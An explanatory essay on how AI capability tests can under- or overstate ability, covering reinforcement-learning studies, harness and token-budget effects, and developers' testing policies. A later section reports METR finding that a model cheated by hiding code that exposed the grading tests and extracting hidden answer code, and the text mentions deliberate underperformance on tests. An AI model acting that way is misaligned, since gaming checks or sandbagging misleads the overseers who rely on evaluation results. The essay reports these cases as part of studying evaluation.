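Researchers average pass@k over many problems, so training can raise a model's score for one attempt per problem while lowering its score for many attempts. Suppose a base model has a 10% chance per attempt of solving each of 80 problems in a set of 100, and no chance of solving the other 20. Its pass@1 is 8% and its pass@256 is almost 80%. If training gives it a 60% chance on 70 problems and no chance on the other 30, its pass@1 rises to 42%, but its pass@256 falls to 70%.

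Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the method behind many recent reasoning models. In this method, a program grades a model's solutions by checking only the final answers, without showing the model how to solve the problems.

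In one experiment, researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on competition mathematics and tested it on 821 similar problems it had not seen.

| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the model's score with one attempt at each problem, but with 256 attempts at each, the trained model solved about 43 fewer problems than it had before training. Results were similar for larger models, for programming and for questions about images. The trained models did better with few attempts and the base models did better with many, even though the base models' prompts contained no solved examples.

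The two models also solved mostly the same problems. The base model solved 23 of the 30 questions on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of them among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved all but one of these. Yue and colleagues also found that the base model assigned high probability to solutions the trained model had written, though they checked this on only two problems. They concluded that this kind of training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already write, but does not give it abilities the base model lacks.

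Distillation, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger one, gave the opposite result. A distilled model scored well above its base model no matter how many attempts each was given, which Yue and colleagues took as a sign that it had learned new ways of reasoning.

Their own figures include exceptions. On the 821 problems, models trained with three of the six algorithms they compared beat the base model at 256 attempts, and on an easier test all six did. The differences are small, but they suggest that a model can be trained without losing its rarer solutions.

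### Right answers from wrong reasoning

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of giving the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts, so one correct answer among so many attempts may be weak evidence of reasoning.

To check whether the base model was reaching correct answers by luck, Yue and colleagues read its solutions to the hardest questions. Of 25 school mathematics problems that the model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, 24 had at least one solution with correct reasoning. The same was true of five out of six AIME problems, excluding one unclear case. The programming results followed the same pattern, and a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of software tests by luck.

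But checking reasoning is hard. One AIME solution they print as correct adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905. The two mistakes cancel, so the model still gets the right answer, 73.

Wen, Liu and colleagues therefore counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were right (*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, 2025). They compared a 32-billion-parameter base model with its trained version. When only the answers were scored, the base model caught up as the number of attempts grew, as in the earlier work. But the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025, up to 1,024 attempts, when the reasoning also had to be right. The gap was especially clear on the 2025 problems, which appeared after the base model's training data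 had been collected.

The benefit was less apparent on two easier sets of problems, and it disappeared on a set with many physics questions. Another AI model judged the reasoning, checking each solution several times, and people checked some of its judgments. The model could still be biased towards the fuller explanations that trained models tend to write.

Better reasoning also doesn't necessarily mean that training has added new reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues explain the improvement by assuming that sound reasoning leads to right answers more often than faulty reasoning does, so rewarding right answers favours sound reasoning. This process starts with sound solutions that the model already writes occasionally.

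*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) instead proposes measuring the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. With τ at 10%, a problem that the model solves once in 256 attempts no longer counts as solved. This excludes most lucky guesses, but also sound solutions that the model rarely finds.

### Problems the model had never solved

If training only concentrates existing ability, a model should not learn to solve problems it could not solve before. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed problems that a 7-billion-parameter base model had failed 256 times in a row. A fair number became solvable early in training. The total number of problems the model could solve still fell, because it lost the ability to solve an even larger number of others.

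One proposed explanation for the losses is the way solutions are selected for reinforcement during training. The model usually makes eight attempts at each problem. If one succeeds, its success rate is probably around one in eight, so its chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) is already almost 100%. Further training on that problem cannot widen the range of problems the model can solve, but it keeps shifting probability towards the solutions the model already produces most often. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) describes a similar process, in which a model settles on a wrong approach before it has sampled the rare correct one.

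When Chen and colleagues trained a model only on problems left unsolved after eight attempts, its pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the base model's. A refined version of the method raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of three questions out of 30. A fall in pass@256 under ordinary training is therefore weak evidence that the model learned nothing new.

These gains may not have been new abilities. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has about a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so the model may already have been able to solve some of the "unsolvable" problems occasionally. When all eight attempts at a problem fail, training gives the model no correct solution to copy. It can only make those wrong answers less likely, so the right answer has to come from what the model has already learned.

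Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) make a stronger case in *RL Grokking Recipe*, using puzzles that no model could have seen before. They took Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry, and invented a programming language for its solutions. A 4-billion-parameter model made 128 attempts at each of the 100 test puzzles in one family. All 12,800 attempts failed, so its average success rate was very probably below one in 4,000.

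Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because a model that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed, but this alone produced almost no complete solutions. When they trained with partial credit first and then rewarded only complete solutions, the model's success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then quickly rose to 100%.

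The puzzle language was new, and the model had only 742 training puzzles and a score for each attempt, so the result is hard to explain as the model becoming more consistent at something it could already do. It may well have known the smaller steps, such as following rules and keeping track of a sequence, and learned to combine them. In other experiments, on programs that simulate bouncing balls, trained models handled harder versions and new combinations of familiar elements but did badly when a problem needed a different kind of insight.

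Research from 2026 has not settled the dispute. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model failed them when it always chose the most likely token, but with random sampling it solved all 29 within 64 attempts. In the study's other experiments, much of the early gain came from learning the expected answer format. But 2,000 further training steps raised accuracy from 30% to 41% even under lenient marking, which the study describes as a modest but real improvement in reasoning.

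Studies of models' internal workings also disagree. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that training changes which answers a model gives but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were close to zero early in training and clearly active by the end. The two studies measured different things, so both could be right. A feature that becomes more active during training might also be a new combination of older ones.

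The most plausible explanation for the conflicting results is that they depend on how well the model could already do the task. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) finds that a trained model often stays so close to its base model that a linear approximation describes the change. It argues that long training on unfamiliar tasks lets a model move further from its base. This fits the contrast between school mathematics, where base models already succeed fairly often, and the robot puzzles, where the starting model always failed. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) likewise concludes that the limit of further training depends on the base model, the task and the length of training.

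That overview also cites a theoretical result that ordinary training cannot make a model produce an output that the base model gives zero probability. This matters little in practice, because a language model gives almost every string of tokens some probability, however tiny, and even random typing would produce a correct proof with enough attempts.

### Where to draw the line

Researchers have used several tests, openly or not, to decide whether training revealed an ability. Each gives an odd answer in some cases.

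| Criterion | Training revealed the ability if ... | A case it decides badly |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | a few examples were enough | One example can teach a new fact, while a hidden ability to answer exam questions took hundreds |
| Compute | training used a tiny share of all compute | The robot puzzles, which the model had failed 12,800 times |
| Content of the examples | the examples did not contain the missing knowledge | A program that learns to play Go only from winning and losing |
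| Success in many attempts | the original model succeeded at least once | Lucky guesses count as ability, and a password-locked model may fail every time |
| Reliability | the original model succeeded often enough | A sound proof that appears once in 200 attempts does not count |
| Transfer | training on one topic improved others | Teaching a general method, such as long division, also helps with problems outside the lesson |

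The robot puzzles show a problem with the compute criterion, which is appealing because post-training can take so little compute. Each training step used 768 attempts, so 600 steps would use about 460,000. Even if every attempt ran to 10,000 tokens, the training would take only about 0.02% of the pre-training compute, assuming that the model was pre-trained on 36 trillion tokens like its larger relative Qwen3-8B. By this measure the model already had the skill before the extra training, which is hard to reconcile with its record of failure.

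The criterion closest to what people usually mean by teaching is whether the training examples contained the missing knowledge. It works well for the French dictionary and explains why distillation seems to add something. But correct demonstrations nearly always contain some of the relevant knowledge, including those that unlocked the password-locked models, which certainly had the skill already. The criterion also implies that reinforcement learning can never add an ability, because it provides no examples. Yet DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go better than any person from the rules and the results of its own games, starting from a random network that nobody would say could already play.

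Several criteria together are more convincing than any one alone. If training on a handful of examples improves a model on many topics the examples don't cover, and the original model sometimes succeeded with sound reasoning, the ability was very probably already there. If the original model failed thousands of times with varied prompts, and needed carefully staged training on the task itself, it makes more sense to say that training added the ability. Many real cases fall between these two, because a model can have all the parts of a skill without being able to put them together.

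A tester can avoid some of the argument by reporting what it took to get the result. "No successes in 12,800 attempts, and 100% after training on 742 puzzles with partial credit" is more informative than "the model can do it" or "the model cannot".

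## How much better testing raises scores, and what it may still miss

A tester who records a score of 40% cannot tell from that number whether the model would have scored 45% or 90% with a better prompt, more tokens or different software around it. The elicitation gap is the difference between the score a test recorded and the score the same model could reach with better elicitation, which covers the prompts, tools, computing budget and light training that testers use to bring out a model's best performance. Nobody can try every technique, so the whole gap can't be measured. Researchers can only measure how much a particular improvement adds, and their results range from almost nothing to most of the score.

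### Converting a better technique into training compute

Ten extra points on a mathematics test may not be worth the same as ten on a test of general knowledge. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore converted such gains into a common unit. The compute-equivalent gain of a technique is the factor by which a developer would have had to increase training compute to get the same improvement without it. If a model trained with compute C scores p, and the technique raises its score to p*, the gain is

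C′ / C

where C′ is the training compute that a model would need to score p* without the technique.

In one of their cases, chain-of-thought prompting raised the 62-billion-parameter PaLM's score on the GSM8K mathematics problems by more than scaling the model up to 540 billion parameters did. Google trained both models on the same amount of text, so the larger one took about 9 times as much training compute. The prompting was therefore equivalent to increasing training compute at least 9-fold. It required no extra training, but each answer took up to ten times as much compute to produce.

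Gains varied more widely for Toolformer, a small model that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. The fine-tuning took about 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly 0.1% of the compute already used to train the model. Afterwards it beat GPT-3, which was trained with 20 times as much compute, on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. It did not improve significantly at translation, although one of its tools was a translation system. The compute-equivalent gain therefore ranged from 1, meaning no gain, to more than 20, depending on the task.

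| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | About 2 to more than 26 | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Chain of thought | More than 9 on many tests | None | Up to 10 times |
| An agent that searches through possible actions | More than 10 on programming | None | About 80 times |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 solutions | More than 26 on mathematics | 0.05% | 200 times |
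| Fine-tuning on instructions and human preferences | None on many tests, more than 3,900 at following instructions | 0.31% | Unchanged |

Most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues examined had a gain above 5, and the fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. They took the scores from other researchers' papers and had little confidence in any single figure. They found smaller gains from chain of thought in newer models. The gain can't be calculated for a task that no model can do without the technique, because no amount of compute would match the technique's effect.

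On a task where scores rise steeply with scale, even a modest gain can turn failure into success. GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition jumped between its two largest versions, which differed about 14-fold in training compute. A technique with a compute-equivalent gain of 14 would have let the smaller version add as well as the larger. A researcher who did not know the technique would have overestimated the compute needed for addition by a factor of about 14.

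### METR's experiments with agents

METR (2024), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, collected 195 moderately difficult tasks, such as building a simple web server or finding the answer to an obscure question online. It then tested several versions of GPT-4 on these tasks while improving the harness, the software that manages a model's context, tools and attempts.

| Model | Harness | Tasks completed |
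|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 base model | Simple, with a demonstration in the prompt | 5% (± 2) |
| GPT-4 after OpenAI's post-training, June 2023 version | Simple | 30% (± 6) |
| The same model | METR's most elaborate | 38% (± 6) |

OpenAI's post-training added about 25 percentage points to the model's score, roughly as much as METR gained by switching from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 in its best harness. METR's own fairly extensive work added only eight more points, a gain that was not statistically significant. METR gave the model tools for editing files, browsing and looking at images. At each step the model proposed eight possible actions, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, chose one.

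METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to make a model much more capable once its developer has competently fine-tuned it to act as an agent. But METR spent only a day or two on the prompt for the base model, so the 25-point gain may be an overestimate. The eight-point gain may be an underestimate, because METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service and did not try some obvious methods, such as training the model on human demonstrations. The experiment also cannot show whether OpenAI's training added a new ability or revealed one the model already had.

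A poor harness can also lower a score. Two publicly available harnesses did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one with the same model.

Critics have since accused METR of using a weak harness itself. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the recent progress in programming came from commercial harnesses, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and that METR's results miss this progress. In February, METR (2026) checked this by running Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex. Neither model seemed to do better than it did in METR's own harnesses. This answers the criticism directly, but only for two models on one set of software tasks.

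Other comparisons have found much larger effects. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed public results for 18 models, each run in more than one harness. In the strongest cases, a harness built for a particular test matched the accuracy of a general-purpose one at about a hundredth of the cost. After allowing for cost and differences between tests, the choice of harness explained more of the variation in scores than the choice of model.

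On GAIA, a test of web research and other assistant tasks, the same change of harness made some models cheaper to run and more accurate but made others worse. On a test of scientific data analysis, nearly every model improved. A tester therefore cannot assume that the best harness for one model will suit another. Gundlach and colleagues measured these effects mainly against a single general-purpose harness, so the effects might have looked smaller against a better one.

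### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The clearest recent case is ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error, and scores higher by using fewer actions. People can solve all of the games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, reports that the model scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

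The harnesses differ in what the model can remember during a game, which takes many separate requests to the model. In the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write down. The other harness, called the Provider Adapter, used features OpenAI had designed for its models. It kept Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compressed the older part of the history when it grew too long, a process called compaction.

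Most OpenAI models have a setting for how much they reason before acting. The table shows the score and total cost, to the nearest thousand dollars, at four of the six levels that ARC Prize tried.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,000 | 98.6% for $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% for $41,000 | 99.9% for $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,000 | 98.0% for $21,000 |
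| None | 35.2% for $50,000 | 96.7% for $23,000 |

The higher-scoring runs cost less, so extra spending cannot explain the improvement. When Astra solved the same game at the same effort in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter. A likely reason is that it did not have to keep rediscovering what it had already worked out.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better in the Provider Adapter with no reasoning effort than in the standard harness with the maximum. That shows how much the harness mattered, but the headline goes too far, because the kind of memory Astra needed to get nearly everything right was not enough for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Sol had scored 7.8% in the standard harness. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that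 retained reasoning and compaction tripled Sol's scores, which still left it far below 99.9%.

The 99.9% score measures the model together with its memory. It is still good evidence about the model, because the Provider Adapter contained no rules or solutions for the games. The people who took the test could also remember their earlier moves. ARC Prize tried a third harness that let Astra write and run code, and Astra wrote maze solvers and planning programs. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human players had no such help.

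ARC Prize will now report both scores. According to The Decoder, it defended the standard harness as a fair way to compare different companies' models. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is the proper comparison between the two. Many reports instead compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which mixes the improvement in the model with the change of harness. The 99.9% score is more relevant to what Astra can do in practice, because developers who build on OpenAI's models can switch on the same features. A tester with only the standard harness would have underestimated Astra's score by 37 percentage points.

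### Two open problems solved, or five

The budget for each attempt also affects the result. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a test of 68 unsolved mathematical problems that Paul Erdős posed or popularised. A model must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. It gets one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. Under these rules, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%, and the other four models solved none.

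Epoch also made less systematic attempts with the same version of Astra, using larger budgets and different harness settings. Across all attempts, Astra solved five.

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra could solve problems 74 and 126 reliably within the official budget. It solved the other three only some of the time, and every success cost more than $300. Epoch spent over $220,000 to get five solutions, or more than $44,000 for each problem solved, compared with about $10,000 in the official test.

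A score can depend heavily on the spending limit, as problem 1 shows. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom's software used GPT-5.6 Sol's prices because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's. Astra turned out to cost about twice as much, so attempts that appeared to reach the $300 limit had cost $545 to $572. Astra disproved problem 1 during the official run, but Adamczewski and Bloom did not count it because the true cost was $405. Under the larger budget Astra had in practice, the score would have been three problems instead of two. Applying the $300 limit afterwards is an imperfect correction, because when Astra reached $300 at the true prices, the software still showed it about $140 to spend. Astra might have worked differently if the software had shown the correct amount.

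Requiring a proof in Lean adds a task demand of the kind Hu and Frank studied, because a model might find a correct argument but fail to write it in a form the computer accepts. When an OpenAI model resolved another Erdős problem, the ordinary proof took 18 pages, while the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because Lean's standard library lacked an important earlier result. Astra's 3% score may therefore be well below the share of problems for which it could find a proof.

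Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. The solutions show that more of the problems were within reach than Epoch's attempts had suggested, but not that Astra could have solved them.

### Token budgets and simulated network attacks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has studied budgets more systematically. In some of its tests, a model must attack a simulated company network without human help. AISI estimates that one of these networks would take a human expert about 20 hours to complete. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed it on a budget of less than 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped every attempt at 10 million would have concluded that none of the models could do it.

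AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with a much larger budget, up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and the model was still making more progress as the budget approached that limit. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later copy of the same model completed the 20-hour network in six of ten attempts and a second network, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. These simulated networks were undefended, so the results do not show how the models would do against a real organisation's defences.

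AISI also has a larger collection of shorter security tasks. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI's study with the security company Irregular, found that models solved about 8% of these tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In AISI's example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. That is between four and five doublings, so each would add about five points.

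The larger budget cost only about $10 per attempt on average. Older models gained less from it, which explains why testers had seen little reason to allow so many tokens.

A fixed token budget is most likely to hide success on long tasks. AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs grows roughly in proportion to how long the task takes a skilled person. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes 80% of the time. For the best recent models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon on security tasks from about 2 hours to about 14. The trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the higher limit, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens.

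A token limit can create a sudden jump in scores. Suppose one model needs 12 million tokens to finish a task and the next version needs 9 million. With a limit of 10 million, the first will always fail and the second will always succeed, although the second uses only a quarter fewer tokens. It is also a mistake to test an old model with a small budget and a new one with a large budget, then credit the new model with the whole improvement. To avoid this, AISI keeps a limit of 2.5 million tokens for its long-term comparisons, though it acknowledges that this limit understates what the models can do.

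More tokens do not always help. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra compute helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program, and little when it gets no useful feedback. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), found that scores levelled off for models from every period it studied. To match a model trained with ten times as much compute, a smaller model needed about 25 times as much compute when answering. Models with more training also scored higher at every budget, so extra tokens can make up for only part of the difference in training.

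With results like these, a single score describes a model's ability poorly. METR (2026) suggests treating ability as a curve showing the score at each amount of money, time or tokens used. If the curve is still rising when the test ends, it gives only a lower limit on what the model can do. A flat curve is better evidence that more of the same resource would not help.

### When a score is too high

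Testing can also overstate ability. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, which is the length of software task the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gave the model over 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness.

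METR uses "cheating" to mean raising the score by exploiting a fault in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its early submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to mark its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, nearly seven working weeks. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a much wider interval, from 13 to 11,400 hours, because this removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

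The estimates differ so widely partly because a fairly small change in the success rate on long tasks can change the horizon a lot. Suppose a model completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 50% of 16-hour tasks, so its 50% horizon is 16 hours. If counting cheating as success raises the second figure to 65%, a standard S-shaped curve through the two points falls to 50% at about 150 hours. Every task in the test is far shorter than that, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the shape of the curve.

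None of the three methods measures the model's ability accurately. Counting a stolen solution as a success overstates the ability being tested, because stealing it does not show that the model could have done the work. Counting it as a failure may understate that ability, because the model may also have been able to solve the task honestly. Leaving out these attempts could also skew the result, because Sol may have been more likely to cheat on the tasks it found hardest. A clean measurement would require closing the loopholes and running the tasks again. METR thinks the wording of the prompt and instructions may also affect how often a model cheats.

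METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement. It judged from the long-term trend, and from other test results OpenAI had supplied, that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks. That judgment is reasonable, but it assumes that Sol did not break the trend.

### Whether the remaining gap can be bounded

Repeated failure can put an upper limit on a model's success rate, but only under the conditions of the test. If a model fails all 100 independent attempts at a task, a tester can be 95% confident that it would succeed in less than 3% of further attempts with the same prompt, harness and budget. That limit no longer applies if any of these changes. At low reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% on ARC-AGI-3 when ARC Prize tested it in the standard harness, and repeating the test would have given about the same score. The Provider Adapter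 raised the score to 98%.

Researchers can rarely repeat expensive tests enough times to establish even this limited result. Epoch made 172 completed attempts at 56 of the Erdős problems that Astra never solved, an average of about three each. If Astra had a one-in-three chance of solving a problem, as it may have had with problems 548 and 571, it would fail three times in a row about 30% of the time.

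New techniques are harder to allow for. In 2022, testers of text-davinci-002 could not have known how far the prompt "Let's think step by step" would raise its arithmetic scores. Sol's scores tripled with no change to its parameters. Both models were available before anyone published the better results, so the earlier scores were too low even though the testers had made no mistake by the standards of the time.

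There is some evidence that the gap is often small. METR gained only eight points from months of improvements to its harness, and Claude Code and Codex brought no clear benefit in its later comparison. Adamczewski and Bloom's harness included helper agents and a library of mathematics papers, neither of which had improved accuracy on another set of open problems. But these results only cover techniques that people had already thought of. A limit found with one generation of models also may not apply to the next. METR's agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens in 2024, while the models AISI tested two years later were still improving at 50 million.

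Evaluators could try to allow for future techniques by looking at how much past ones helped. Eli and Joel tried this on the Alignment Forum, using compute-equivalent gains, and warned that their attempt contained a lot of guesswork. Guesswork is hard to avoid because the gains that Davidson and colleagues found vary so widely. A margin that covered a fivefold gain would be far too small for the improvement in following instructions, but one large enough for that improvement would suggest that almost any model might be able to do almost anything.

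Fine-tuning a model on a task gives stronger evidence about whether it has a hidden ability than trying more prompts does. A model that still fails after training on good demonstrations is less likely to have the ability, although some of the password-locked models did not fully recover skills they certainly had. A model might also deliberately underperform on a test, and repeated attempts and larger budgets could then give the same misleading result.

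A tester can therefore support a limited claim, for example that nobody is likely to get a model to complete a certain task for under $1,000 with the techniques known today. How long that claim stays useful depends partly on who controls the model. A company that runs the model on its own computers can test it again when a better technique appears, and restrict access if necessary. Once the company has published the model's parameters, anyone with a copy can apply techniques developed after the company tested the model.

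## What developers and governments do about surprise and incomplete testing

A developer may fail to foresee what its next model will be able to do, or it may test a finished model and miss something the model can already do. Frequent tests during training help against surprise, especially if they include easier tasks that models tend to master before a dangerous one. But if a bad prompt or a small budget hides an ability, repeating the same test won't reveal it. Developers also need stronger tests and a safety margin for techniques their testers did not try.

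### What people concluded from the dispute

In 2023, more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments. One of their reasons was that developers were racing to build unpredictable models with emergent capabilities. Schaeffer and colleagues published their paper soon after, and Stanford HAI presented it as an answer to this worry. If abilities grow smoothly under a fair score, developers are unlikely to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, by accident. Schaeffer said that if it emerges, "we should be able to see it coming."

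That conclusion goes further than the experiments, because Schaeffer and colleagues rescored answers from existing models and did not forecast how a new model would perform. The argument also addresses only whether abilities come as a surprise. An ability that people predict can still be dangerous, and the prediction is useful mainly because it gives them time to prepare.

The paper nevertheless influenced politicians. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that advises policymakers, the science committee of the US House of Representatives wrote that "rigorous statistical analysis" had debunked the original claim of emergence. CSET was more cautious, pointing out that smooth measures are hard to find for complex tasks. Its example was a RAND Corporation experiment in which groups of researchers spent hundreds of hours writing and scoring plans for biological attacks,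 some with a language model and some without. The models of the time did not seem to help. It is easy to give partial credit for a sum with one wrong digit, but much harder to find a score that would show at what scale a later model will start to help with such a plan.

CSET also stressed that sudden jumps in dangerous abilities could leave too little time for precautions. For example, the results of the RAND experiment came almost a year after GPT-4's release. Even a perfect forecast of a test score would not establish what the model could do in the world, which CSET thought might be harder to predict.

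Evidence of hidden abilities supports a different policy, in which developers keep retesting old models as better techniques appear.

### Putting both precautions on one scale

Companies have often scheduled tests by effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method. For example, tripling both the computing power and the efficiency of the algorithms increases effective compute ninefold. Davidson and colleagues' compute-equivalent gain measures the benefit of a better technique in similar units, so a developer can allow for surprise and weak elicitation together.

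Suppose a model becomes dangerous at an effective compute of T. A company tests its models each time effective compute grows by a factor of f, and techniques that its testers did not use are worth a further factor of g. A model that just passes one test can grow almost f-fold before the next. Users with better techniques could then make it perform like a model with g times more compute still. To be safe, the company has to sound the alarm at

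T / (f × g)

If f is 4 and g is 9, the alarm has to sound at one thirty-sixth of the dangerous level. Testing continuously would reduce f to 1, but the company would still have to stop at one-ninth of that level. Neither frequent testing nor good elicitation can make up for the lack of the other.

The formula cannot give a developer a reliable number, because nobody knows T in advance and g varies enormously from task to task. It does show how large a margin might have to be, and why companies have found it difficult to commit to one.

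### From fixed intervals to judgement

The earliest company policies gave numbers for how often to test models. In the first version of its framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. To cover the gap between tests, it planned to use early-warning evaluations designed to leave a safety buffer before a model reached a Critical Capability Level, its term for a threshold of severe risk.

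Anthropic also included numbers in its policy at first, then removed most of them. The table shows how the policy changed from 2023 to the current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Version | Timing | Elicitation | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Tests every three months | 1% of compute | Sixfold buffer |
| October 2024 | Tests at a fourfold increase in effective compute, or after six months of post-training improvements | Match the effort expected of potential attackers | Informal estimate of what further scaling and research would add |
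| July 2026 | Risk Report every three to six months, with extra analyses for much more capable models | No set method, but "significant effort" to investigate the case for risk | No set figure |

Anthropic said a three-month schedule had led its teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones and better methods. It dropped the 1% rule because new research can make a specific method outdated, and it dropped the sixfold buffer because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be.

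Both reasons are sensible, and the old buffer was probably too small anyway. With tests at every fourfold increase in compute, a sixfold buffer would leave room only for techniques worth up to a 1.5-fold increase. Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues examined were worth more than a fivefold increase. But replacing a number with an informal estimate makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept its promise.

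A large margin below a threshold can make up for poor elicitation. In a LessWrong discussion of the post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team acknowledged "significant under-elicitation" in the company's tests, but said the models were so far from the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to take them across. This argument gets weaker as models become more capable and the margin shrinks.

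### What the current policies require

Until this year, Anthropic backed its tests with a general commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, as stated in the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. In February 2026, the company separated what it would do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

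Anthropic now relies heavily on its Risk Reports. Each covers all of its publicly deployed models, the evidence about what they can do, and the reasons for thinking that the benefits justify the risks. Between reports, Anthropic publishes a further analysis if it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than those already analysed. If it judges that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misaligned behaviour or automated research, it has 30 days to publish the analysis. These rules depend on the company noticing the change, so if weak elicitation hid a new ability, it could also prevent the extra analysis that might have found it.

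One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns unexpectedly fast overall progress, where trends have been easier to forecast than on single tasks. The company will treat AI research as dramatically accelerated if general ability improves at twice the rate it would otherwise expect, and twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Automation must also plausibly be a substantial cause. Anthropic says the threshold has been difficult to define precisely, and it has revised it twice this year.

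In its assessment *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, welcomed the Risk Reports but noted that they still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. GovAI preferred honesty about constraints to promises that a company would not keep, but it worried that competitors would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

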